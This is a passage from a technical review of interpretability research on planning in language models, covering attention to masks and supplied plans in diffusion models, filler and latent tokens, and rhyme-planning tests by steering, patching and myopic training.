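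| Model and rule for choosing the token | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, highest probability | 16.8% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| Dream, highest attention to settled text | 21.2% | 16.2% | 15.2% |
| LLaDA, highest probability | 19.9% | 23.8% | 16.1% |
| LLaDA, highest attention to settled text | 28.5% | 30.3% | 32.7% |

Choosing which blank to fill by attention gave better results in all six comparisons, and it doubled LLaDA's accuracy on the longest answers. The weights therefore carry useful information about which word to fill in next, but that information may simply be which blanks are close to existing text. Tokens mostly attend to their neighbours, so the rule tends to choose a blank beside existing text and fill the answer outwards from the prompt. Comparing it with a rule that always chose the blank nearest to existing text would show how much attention adds.

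Deng and colleagues built a training method, AGDO, on this analysis. It trains the model to fill in tokens in the order given by their valid attention scores. It also gives more weight to "attention hubs", the tokens that receive the most attention from others, because they say these hubs have a disproportionate influence on the other tokens. In the supervised stage of training, accuracy on MATH-500 was 51.7% for the standard method they started from, 52.7% with the attention-based order alone, 52.4% with the extra weight alone and 53.7% with both. Random weights gave 51.9%.

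The random weights are a useful control, though weighting the hubs did only half a point better. As with Li and colleagues' anchor tokens, a training gain doesn't show that attending to the hubs makes other tokens depend on them.

### Attention to a supplied plan

*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (St Sauver, 2026) makes the most explicit use of such maps as evidence about plans, though the plan in question was written by another model. The paper argues that diffusion models have a coordination problem. An autoregressive model can build each sentence on the one before, but a diffusion model has to predict the tokens at positions 50 and 500 at the same time. A short plan in the prompt could help because every masked position can attend to it from the first step.

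St Sauver had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an autoregressive model from Anthropic, write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem and added the plan to LLaDA's prompt. LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.6% to 87.2%. The same plans raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, which is autoregressive, from 82.0% to 87.7%. This gain is about half as large as LLaDA's, which fits the coordination hypothesis. But the two models gained about the same on competition maths (6.0 and 6.6 points), and both gained 12.1 points on Countdown.

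To show how the plans worked, St Sauver extracted attention weights from 9 layers at 17 denoising steps while LLaDA solved 10 GSM8K problems. The weights measure how much positions in the answer attended to each part of the text. The paper reports the figures for the plan and the answer, and the last row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| Part of the text | Share of positions | Attention at the first step | Attention at the last step |
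|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 24.0% | 42.6% | 25.2% |
| Answer | 55% | 26.8% | 46.9% |
| The problem and any other prompt text | 21% | 30.6% | 27.9% |

At the first step, when the whole answer was blank, the plan's share of attention was 1.8 times its share of positions. By the last step, the two shares were almost equal. St Sauver calls this direct evidence that the plan is a "frozen scaffold", a fixed point around which the blank positions coordinate.

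A baseline of equal attention to every position is a sensible correction for length, but at the first step more than half of the positions were blank and carried little information. The blank positions received only about half of an equal share of attention, so the prompt received 1.6 times its equal share on average. The plan received 1.8 times its share and the rest of the prompt about 1.5 times. The plan therefore received more attention than the other readable text, but by much less than the comparison with equal attention suggests. The later decline has a similar explanation, because the answer filled with text that drew attention away.

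St Sauver also found that attention to the plan was higher at the first step than at the last in all nine layers, and concluded that a few specialized heads could not be responsible. Layer averages don't support this conclusion, because a few heads in each layer could produce the same pattern.

As a control, St Sauver repeated the measurement with plans from a weaker model, plans that recommended a plausible but wrong strategy, and random tokens. All three received more than their share of attention at the first step.

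| Text added to the prompt | Rank by attention at the first step | Change in GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | +11.6 points |
| Plan by Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | −7.2 points |
| Plan with a wrong strategy | 3 | −16.1 points |
| Random tokens | 4 | +2.6 points |

Another part of the paper reports slightly different losses for the two harmful kinds of plan, 6.8 and 16.3 points, but the same pattern. Random tokens helped a little despite receiving the least attention, while the wrong strategies received more attention and did the most harm. St Sauver acknowledges that LLaDA "reads plans indiscriminately" and that whatever separates good plans from bad ones happens later in the computation.

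The comparison gives some support to the attention map, because the three coherent texts received more attention than the random tokens and also had larger effects, whether helpful or harmful. With four conditions and 10 problems, this is only suggestive, and attention did not track effect size among the coherent texts, since the wrong strategies had the largest effect but received the least attention of the three. Extra attention at the first step cannot show that LLaDA has a plan, let alone a useful one.

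The accuracy results, however, show that LLaDA uses the plan's content. Changing the plan's strategy lowered accuracy by 16 points, whereas changing only its numbers left accuracy about one point below the no-plan level. Shuffling the words of a good plan reduced the gain to 4.4 points. St Sauver also classified 169 wrong answers by hand and found none in which the model had ignored the plan. In 59% of the wrong answers, the plan was right but the arithmetic was wrong.

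This evidence comes from changing the text, and it would be just as strong without the attention weights. To test whether early attention provides the scaffold, one could block attention to the plan during only the first few steps or only the last few, and compare how much accuracy falls. If the scaffold account is correct, blocking the early steps should lower accuracy more.

Following a supplied plan is also different from making one. The plan here is explicit, in Maar and colleagues' terms, and came from outside the model. When St Sauver had LLaDA write its own plan and then use it to solve the problem, accuracy was 74.9%, about the same as without a plan. LLaDA might still represent later words internally while it fills in an answer, but its attention to Claude's plan isn't evidence for or against that.

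Attention to inserted text was also a poor guide to its effect in another setting. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted when a model's output was breaking down. A scrambled message with unusual words received the most attention but had no effect on behaviour. The only message that had an effect, a conversational one in the first person, received less. In St Sauver's study, by contrast, random tokens received the least attention, so the tendency to attend more to coherent text does not hold in general.

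## What placeholder positions do when they are added, hidden or removed

An attention map can show that a diffusion model attends to its blank positions, but not what those positions contribute. Researchers can test their contribution by hiding the blanks from one another, adding more or filling them in, and checking whether the output changes. Autoregressive models have no such blanks, but researchers can insert other placeholders, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer, and test them similarly.

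### Hiding masked positions from one another

In each denoising step, a masked diffusion model predicts a token for every blank but keeps only some of its predictions. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) examines whether the discarded predictions still help the model choose the tokens it keeps. In the paper, a "latent token" is a blank that the model leaves empty in the current step but can attend to while filling another.

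They trained small transformers, with 6 to 46 million parameters, that differed in what a blank could attend to. Full attention, the usual arrangement, lets a blank attend to every position, while independent attention limits it to settled text and itself. In the earlier "Terry spends" example, the first blank's attention weights were 0.20 on the two later blanks combined and 0.20 on "dollars". Independent attention would set the weights on the later blanks to zero and, if the scores stayed the same, raise the weight on "dollars" to 0.25.

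The table shows percentage accuracy on three kinds of puzzle. In zebra puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to work out which attributes belong to which house. This version of Countdown gives the solver five numbers. The models filled one blank per step, either in random order or by choosing the most confident prediction from eight candidates.

| Order of filling and attention among blanks | Sudoku | Zebra | Countdown |
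|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first, full | 80.2 | 96.9 | 27.3 |
| Most confident first, independent | 68.1 | 71.5 | 18.4 |
| Random, full | 12.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| Random, independent | 4.1 | 14.3 | 9.4 |

Hiding the blanks from one another lowered accuracy in every case, by as much as 25 points on Zebra puzzles. It also roughly halved the number of tokens the models had to process. But the order in which the blanks were filled mattered far more on Sudoku and Zebra, where choosing the most confident prediction added 68 and 70 points respectively with full attention. Latent tokens therefore explain only part of how well diffusion models do on these puzzles.

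What a model computes at one blank could help it fill another, as in a Sudoku row. Suppose the row still needs a 4 and a 7, and the column of the second blank already contains a 4. The second blank must then be 7, which leaves 4 for the first. If the model works this out at the second blank, it can attend to that position when filling the first and use the result.

Models trained separately can differ in other ways, so He and colleagues also varied the number of latent tokens within a single trained model. This model ordered the blanks by when it would fill them and used causal attention among them, so each blank could attend only to itself and the blanks before it. The first blank normally attended to no other blank, but the researchers could give it more latent tokens without retraining by moving other blanks in front of it.

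Accuracy rose with the number of latent tokens in most settings. The exception was a model trained directly on Sudoku puzzles, which showed no strong trend. A model trained to generate whole boards did improve on the same puzzles. He and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the training data but did not test this. They also applied the method to an existing model of similar design on ordinary web text. The perplexity of its generated text fell from about 48 to 40, compared with 36.5 for a model with full attention.

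This is good evidence that blanks contribute to the choice of other tokens. It does not show what they contribute, because He and colleagues did not read out the vectors at the blanks or replace them with vectors from another run. The blanks might hold guesses at the missing tokens, as the training objective encourages, or a summary of the constraints not yet met.

### Giving latent tokens to an autoregressive model

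He and colleagues then built a model that generates text from left to right but has latent tokens. They put mask tokens in the unwritten part of the answer, removed the causal mask and trained the model to predict all the missing tokens. At each step of generation, the model keeps only its prediction for the next token and discards the rest.

| Model | Generating a Sudoku board | Solving a Sudoku | Zebra | Countdown |
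|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autoregressive | 27.4% | 5.5% | 54.7% | 2.6% |
| With latent tokens | 78.3% | 53.6% | 68.8% | 8.6% |

The new model did much better on every task, and on all but Countdown it also beat a diffusion model that filled its blanks in random order. However, several things changed at once. The new model has more positions to compute with, and it can attend in both directions within the puzzle.

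A further experiment, on 36-by-36 Sudoku boards, separates the effect of training from that of extra positions. One set of models learned to predict the tokens at a limited number of upcoming positions. Another set had the same extra positions but learned to predict only the next token. As the number of positions grew, the first set produced better boards and the second produced worse ones. Extra positions helped only when training had taught the model to store something useful there. Even with that training, a few positions were not enough, since the model that predicted eight tokens at a time did worse than a standard autoregressive model.

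### When extra masks get in the way

Adding more masks can also make a model's predictions worse. In *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2026), Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues tested LLaDA and Dream on 16 sets of questions with one-token answers. In one set, the model had to work out from examples that it should choose the adjective from a list of three words. The prompt mixed 10 examples of this rule with 40 of an unrelated one, such as choosing the largest number. A single mask stood for the answer, and the researchers added more masks after it. They then ran one denoising step and scored only the prediction at the first mask.

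Adding masks lowered LLaDA's accuracy by up to 23 percentage points in the base version and 27 in the version trained to follow instructions. Adding dots instead lowered it by at most 3 and 10 points, so a long run of identical tokens explains only part of the harm. Dream's accuracy fell by 6 and 8 points with about 20 extra masks, and dots affected it about as much.

In LLaDA, the extra masks generally did more harm when the prompt contained more irrelevant examples, which suggests that they interfered with finding the useful ones. Piskorz and colleagues also used gradients to measure how sensitive the answer was to each token. In the base version of LLaDA, the average score was 0.234 for the extra masks and 0.005 for the other tokens. The masks scored even higher in the base version of Dream, at 0.282, although they did much less harm there. The gradients therefore show that the models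 are sensitive to masks, but they don't predict how much accuracy will fall.

Filling in the masks over 40 denoising steps restored the lost accuracy, at the cost of many more passes through the model. Piskorz and colleagues also found a remedy that works with few steps. They fine-tuned LLaDA on pairs of inputs that were identical except for the number of masks at the end, using the objective

loss = α × (error on the answer) + β × (difference between the two predictions)

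where α and β set the importance of each term. The difference is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 with five extra masks, and 0.4 and 0.6 with fifty, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. About 1,200 training steps on general instructions made LLaDA much less sensitive to extra masks. Training on the error term alone did not have a similar effect. The harm is therefore a product of LLaDA's training and not an unavoidable result of its architecture.

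Blanks can help in one study and harm in the other because they have different roles. Each blank in a Sudoku stands for a digit that restricts the others, and He and colleagues trained their models on that task. In the word questions, the extra masks did not stand for anything that could help choose the answer. LLaDA also had to answer in one step, with every mask still present, whereas the Sudoku models removed one blank at a time. This explanation also fits the large Sudoku boards, where extra positions without suitable training made the results worse. Testing it directly would require both kinds of blank in the same model.

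Blanks can be useful without containing guesses about later words. According to *DPad* (2025), the blanks beyond the text currently being written act as a scratchpad. They gather information from earlier text, and the positions being filled retrieve it in later layers. A large attention weight on a distant blank could therefore mean that the model is using the prompt indirectly.

### Models converted to diffusion

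Converting an autoregressive model into a diffusion model gives it blanks it didn't have before, and seems to reorganize its computation on some tasks. As described earlier, Kong and colleagues found that Dream shared almost none of its strongest connections for Countdown with the model it came from, and that the important components had moved to early layers. The same happened in a second pair of models, LLaMA 2 and DiffuLLaMA. The average layer of the important components fell from 17.1 to 5.3 on Countdown, and from 13.1 to 3.9 on filling a gap in a text.

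The diffusion model needs its highest-ranked early components to solve an easier form of Countdown with three numbers. When Kong and colleagues set the outputs of these components in layers 2 to 8 to zero, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 35.2%. It stayed at 89.4% in a control that disabled random dimensions or components in layers 16 to 24.

This result does not yet connect the early-layer components to planning. Every later layer builds on the early ones, so damage there might lower accuracy on any task. Disabling the same components on the name task, or the corresponding ones in the original autoregressive model, would show whether the effect is specific. The move to early layers also occurs outside Kong and colleagues' "global" tasks. On a task that only requires a year later than one in the prompt, the average layer fell from 18.7 to 14.4 in one pair and from 17.3 to 11.7 in the other.

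Kong and colleagues acknowledge that conversion changes the training objective, the data and the way the model generates text together. So although the reorganization is real, their experiment can't show that the blanks caused it. Blocking attention among the blanks in Dream would test this more directly.

### Filler and pause tokens

An autoregressive model can use meaningless tokens, such as dots, placed between a question and its answer. Each one passes through every layer, so the model can do more computation before it has to answer. This extra computation runs in parallel. A result the last layer produces at one dot can't return to the first layer for further work, because the next token is another dot.

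Early results were mostly discouraging. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from replacing a model's written reasoning with dots. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use filler like this, but only with special training on reasoning steps that can run in parallel. Goyal and colleagues tested pause tokens, which give a model time before it answers. These tokens helped when models had seen them during pretraining, but gave mixed results when introduced only in fine-tuning. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) groups pause tokens with gist tokens, which condense a longer text into a few reusable positions.

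More recent models can use filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with public weights. One task was to compute sums such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% with 100 or more filler tokens, and its accuracy on chains of equations rose from 31% to 61%. Dots, numbers and letters in order worked about equally well, scrambled sequences helped less, and filler before the question did not help.

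The attention weights suggested how the model used the filler. The position that produces the answer put up to 15.8% of its attention on the question without filler, and 3–4% in the same layer with it. The dots received 13% of that position's attention when there were 10 of them and 18% when there were 100. In the middle layers, the dots put 5–12% of their own attention on the question. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from the question to the dots to the answer. Taken alone, the weights could also reflect attention sinks or the presence of more positions.

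Two further experiments support the relay. The first applied the logit lens to the filler dots in questions that asked for a sum, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. The first element's number was readable mainly at the early dots and the second's at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not, so the model had retrieved the facts and failed to add them.

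The other experiment replaced the keys and values at the filler positions with those from a different question. For example, the original question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the replacements might come from a question asking for tungsten's atomic number plus 93, which is 167. Across 500 pairs of questions, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates with 100 filler dots. The model gave that answer 13% of the time. The rate was probably low because the model could still attend to the original question.

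The effect also depended on which filler positions were replaced. For sums of two facts, replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable produced 93% of the change in rank that came from replacing all the filler. Replacing the other 41 had much less effect. This is strong evidence that the filler positions hold intermediate results that the model uses.

A model can hold an intermediate result without planning. In the Mozart question, the model needs the number 35 to calculate its next piece of text, but the answer doesn't shape any wording in between, because the dots are the same whatever the answer is. This is also true when the model writes the filler itself, as Kimi K2.5 did in one test, where 25 dots raised its accuracy on equations from 28.7% to 39.2%. The backward condition for planning is not met, as in the earlier example of "The capital of Texas is Austin".

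A gain from filler does not always show that the model computed something about the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of them.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
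|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

The effect depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but the researchers could not insert the filler into its answers themselves, which they warn may have biased the result.

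Some kinds of filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication, but counting did not. In one test without worked examples in the prompt, the gain remained when the researchers blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text, so the model could not have used the filler positions to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may have redistributed attention or helped by changing the positions of other tokens. Filler can also change how a model answers. Lists of animals or colours reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication to almost zero because the model stopped using the required short format.

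Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths through trees and found that it stored partial paths at spare positions, which they called register tokens. The spare positions serve as working memory here, as they do in the Mozart example, but the partial paths are a better candidate for planning because they concern steps the model has yet to write, whereas Mozart's age is only used to work out the next answer.

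### DiffusionGemma's changing canvas

DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, uses random tokens instead of masks as placeholders. It starts with a canvas of 256 of them. In each denoising step, it keeps the tokens it predicts with fairly high confidence and replaces the rest with new random ones. Each position also receives a vector that encodes the model's probabilities for that position from the previous step.

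An attention map would be especially easy to misread here. At the first step, the columns to the right would be labelled with ordinary words chosen at random. At later steps, a column might still be labelled with a random word even though the vector at that position already contained a good guess at the final word.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors that the model passes from one step to the next. When they restricted these vectors to tokens with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a token in the finished text at the same position or within ten places of it. This criterion is generous, since a common word such as "the" will often occur within ten places by chance, but the result suggests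 that most of what the model carries forward is guesses about the text.

The guesses also show later positions correcting earlier ones. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. By the fourth step, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning further along the canvas and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 does not count. An autoregressive model can't change a token it has already written. DiffusionGemma can revise its guesses, but it sometimes settles on a wrong answer before the reasoning is complete.

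The model also seems to estimate the length of its response early. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted after one step that everything beyond position 55 would be empty, and the final response had 50 tokens. The estimate remained accurate when the researchers asked for different numbers of sentences. But the requested number of sentences already gives a good idea of the length, so the model may not need foresight to estimate it. To count as planning, the estimate would also have to influence the wording, which the experiment did not test.

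Readable guesses alone do not show how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues use "variable transparency" for the ability to understand each intermediate state, and "algorithmic transparency" for the ability to reconstruct the process connecting those states. Any position on DiffusionGemma's canvas can influence any other at each step, unlike in an autoregressive model, so even a complete record of the guesses leaves many possible explanations. In a shorter account of the audit, Engels, McDougall and colleagues conclude that they understand some of the model's methods, but that the model is still less algorithmically transparent than comparable autoregressive models.

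In one example, Engels and colleagues asked the model for a sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told it to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. In some runs, the model first put a 3 on the canvas, filled in the following terms and only then replaced the 3 with "Gold". Engels and colleagues say that the temporary 3 was causally necessary for the later terms. The order of events makes this plausible, but they inferred it from watching the predictions change. To test this, they could replace the 3 with another digit partway through and check whether the later terms change to match. They list this kind of activation patching between denoising steps as an open problem.

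## Testing for planning by intervention

Researchers have run patching experiments of this kind on autoregressive models, mostly with rhyming couplets. The first line of a couplet fixes the sound of the last word in the second line but leaves most of the second line's other words open. If a model plans, it should represent the rhyme before it writes the second line, and changing that representation should change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

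The alternative is improvisation, in which the need to rhyme affects only the model's choice of the last word in the second line.

### Planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected to find that the model was improvising.

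To trace how the model arrived at "rabbit", they trained a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the feed-forward networks with 30 million features. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features influenced one another on this text. At the line break before the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later promoted the word "rabbit". They also promoted "like", through features that respond just before a comparison.

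The graph is only a hypothesis about the model, because the transcoder reproduces the model imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested it by intervening on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model dropped the simile and wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green", the line's last word changed only if they intervened at the line break.

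Researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. A couplet about moonlight, for example, ended with a green meadow. The model changed the words before the rhyme to fit the new ending, so these experiments provide evidence for both forward and backward planning.

It is less certain how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or Haiku may not always plan.

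The graphs also held attention patterns fixed, so they could not show why any head attended to the line break. Kamath and colleagues later designed QK attribution to show why heads attend where they do.

### Steering 23 open models

Outside researchers could not repeat these experiments because Haiku's weights are not public. Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method, activation steering, adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. To change a rhyme from "-ain" to "-ight", they averaged the model's internal vectors over first lines with each ending and computed

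steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" − average for "-ain")

They added this vector at a single position in one layer while the model wrote the second line. They used 85 lines from each of ten rhyme families to compute the vectors and another 20 to test them, with 50 completions per line.

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one without steering. The clearest exceptions were two small base models that rhymed poorly anyway.

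To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to supply a new last word. For example, the fragment "And stood for years, enduring every" originally ended in "trick". Without the first line, the model has no word to rhyme with. If it still chooses a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, the remaining words must already make that rhyme more likely.

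This was true of all the models. When steering had changed the rhyme, the fragments led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered fragments led to the original. Steering had therefore changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In one couplet, it changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

Some of this effect could come from topic rather than sound. Lines that end in "night", "light" or "bright" are often about similar things, so the average may capture their subject too. Maar and colleagues replaced training lines in families where one ending word was too common, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

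They found a similar effect in short answers to questions. Steering a model from a noun such as "elephant" to one such as "whale" made it use "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. This is evidence of backward planning, although the model only has to look one word ahead.

Steering at the last word of the first line affected all 23 models, but steering at the line break strongly affected only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The effect at the last word is easier to explain without a plan. Replacing "fright" with "fear" in the prompt would also change the rhyme, but that wouldn't make the word "fright" the model's plan. Steering at that word may do much the same thing inside the model.

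### Rhyme information at the line break

Ma and Rui tested whether rhyme information moves to the line break and affects the output from there. They examined 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did, but in couplets, probes at the line break did far better.

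Closeness to the rhyme alone did not explain this, because probes at the first word of the second line were less accurate in the larger models. In Gemma 3, the largest gap between the two positions grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In the other two families, the gap was clearly above zero only in larger models.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fear", copied its internal vector at one position, and inserted it into a run on a line ending in "fright". They counted how often the next line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results for some of the models, with the vectors replaced in every layer.

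| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the line break had a substantial effect only in Gemma 3 27B. When Ma and Rui patched that model one layer at a time, the last word was the effective position in early layers. Around layer 30, the effect of patching the last word dropped sharply and the effect of patching the line break rose, peaking at 63% in layer 33. They call this shift a handoff. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, the last word remained the effective position throughout.

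These rates come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each, and the rate in layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across the pairs. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is much too large to dismiss.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find an effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B and little or none in Qwen3 or Llama. Maar and colleagues also found one in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. The studies differ mainly in what they count as planning. Maar and colleagues count a representation of the rhyme's sound at the last word of the first line, if it shapes the second line. Ma and Rui look for a separate site at the line break and do not require the words before the rhyme to change.

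### Why probing, patching and steering can disagree

An invented example shows how the three methods can give different answers about the same position. Suppose a model chooses between rhymes with "fright" and "fear" according to

score = 0.6 × (signal at the last word) + 0.4 × (signal at the line break)

Each signal is +1 for "fright" and −1 for "fear", and the model rhymes with "fright" if the score is positive. After a line ending in "fright", both signals are +1 and the score is 1. A probe at the line break can identify the rhyme perfectly.

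Patching the line break changes its signal to −1. The score falls to 0.2, so the model still rhymes with "fright". Steering adds −3, which is 1.5 times the difference between the two signals, and changes the line break's signal to −2. The score is then −0.2, so the rhyme changes. If the coefficients were 1 and 0 instead, neither intervention would have any effect, but the probe would work just as well.

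In most of Ma and Rui's larger models, the line break seems close to this last case. Some heads may attend from the line break to the rhyme word and copy its sound to the line break, although later positions never use the copy. The probe would then be detecting the result of attention to earlier text. A model might store information it doesn't use because the same heads may be useful at other positions, which would fit Rofin and colleagues' point about shared parameters.

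A failed patch does not always mean that the information was unused, because the model may have another copy. In Qwen3 32B, however, patching the last word in late layers still changed the rhyme, even though the line break already held information about the original rhyme. This is good evidence that the model relied on the last word. Steering the line break also had almost no effect in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, so the strength of the intervention does not explain the negative result.

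In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40, compared with a peak of 63% for patching. The two experiments used different prompts, so the rates are not directly comparable. Steering can also push a vector beyond its normal values, so the model may respond to information it doesn't ordinarily use. Ma and Rui acknowledge that patching has a similar limitation, since an inserted representation may have an influence that the original did not.

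The results also depend on the choice of vector. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models with individual features for rhyming sounds. This changed the final word with moderate success, and more reliably in larger models. The success rate was higher when they also counted assonant rhymes. The wording before the rhyme changed to some extent, but they concluded that the models lacked strong backward planning. Maar and colleagues' averages may include information that a single sound feature leaves out. Their test is also easier to pass, because a line can lead to the right rhyme more often than chance without doing so reliably.

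*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, introduces the Jacobian lens, a technique intended to bring decoding closer to causation. For each layer, the lens measures how small changes to an internal vector affect the model's output at the current and later positions, averaged over 1,000 texts. It then lists the words that a given vector makes the model more likely to produce.

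When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens's list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. An ordinary probe only needs to find information that correlates with a later word, whereas the lens is built from effects on the output. But those effects are averaged over many texts, so if the lens showed "rabbit" at a line break, researchers would still have to change that representation to find out whether it affected that couplet.

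### Planning in other tasks

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applied its suppression test, described earlier, to Gemma 2 2B to tell planning from improvisation. Gemma improvised on the rhyming task that Haiku had solved by planning. It sometimes planned and sometimes improvised on short programming problems, even switching between the two from one token to the next. Instruction training refined planning that was already present in the base model.

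A correct rhyme is therefore not enough to show that a model planned it. One good example of planning does not show that a model always plans either, which is also a reason to be cautious about the Haiku result.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* measured planning without choosing a target word. It compressed the models' internal vectors into short codes and estimated the mutual information between those codes and the text that followed. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A code provides one bit if it reveals which of two equally likely continuations will come next, and zero bits if it is unrelated to the continuation.

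The study covered artificial grammars, path-finding and ordinary text. The codes were informative further ahead on some tasks than on others. Predictions relied most on recent computations, although earlier ones remained informative. The models also kept information about valid continuations that they did not write, which suggests that a model may represent several possibilities at once, as Haiku did with "rabbit" and "habit".

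But mutual information, like a probe's accuracy, cannot show that the model used what it represented.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Pre-caching is deliberate preparation for later positions, while breadcrumbs are features that were useful for the next token anyway. Wu and colleagues distinguished them by changing how a model is trained.

A model's total loss is the sum of its prediction errors at all positions. If position 10 attends to position 3, an error at position 10 also changes what the model learns to compute at position 3. This training signal can teach the model to store information at position 3 that doesn't help the prediction there but will help later. Wu and colleagues removed these signals, so the computation at each position was trained only on that position's own prediction error. They call this myopic training.

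A model trained this way can still attend to earlier text, but its training never rewarded storing information there for later use. The myopia gap is the amount by which this model's loss exceeds an ordinary model's, and it estimates how much pre-caching helps.

Wu and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task that should strongly reward pre-caching. Each position n contains a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ that is either 0 or 1. The model has to output

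yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

If the switch is 0, the answer is the current number. If it is 1, the answer is the sum of ten sines, one for each of the previous ten numbers. The sine of 10xₙ is never needed at position n, but computing it there saves later positions from computing ten sines at once.

The ordinary two-layer transformer learned to do this. Probes found the current number's sine after the first layer and the sines of the previous ten numbers after the second. When the switch was 1 in 30% of cases, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answered zero. When the switch was 1 in only 1% of cases, the ordinary model still had a far lower loss than the myopic model (0.096 against 1.10), even though each sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed.

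The results were very different for ordinary language. Using the GPT-2 architecture with 124 million parameters, the researchers compared three models trained from scratch:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, while the full benefit of using earlier text is 5.33 − 3.28 = 2.05. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of that benefit, even though it never learned to prepare for later positions. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where it could use all its computation for the next token, but soon fell behind.

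The researchers also trained a model to predict only the next token, using information about earlier text from the frozen ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, which was 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. The ordinary model therefore gives up very little accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation for small models.

Pre-caching seemed to matter more in larger models, up to Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues took models that were already trained and continued training them with or without the signals from later positions. Part of the gap between the two versions may therefore reflect the difficulty of changing an existing model.

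Their multiplication experiments also suggest that models need pre-caching to use filler tokens. This fits He and colleagues' finding that extra positions helped only when the model had been trained to store something useful in them.

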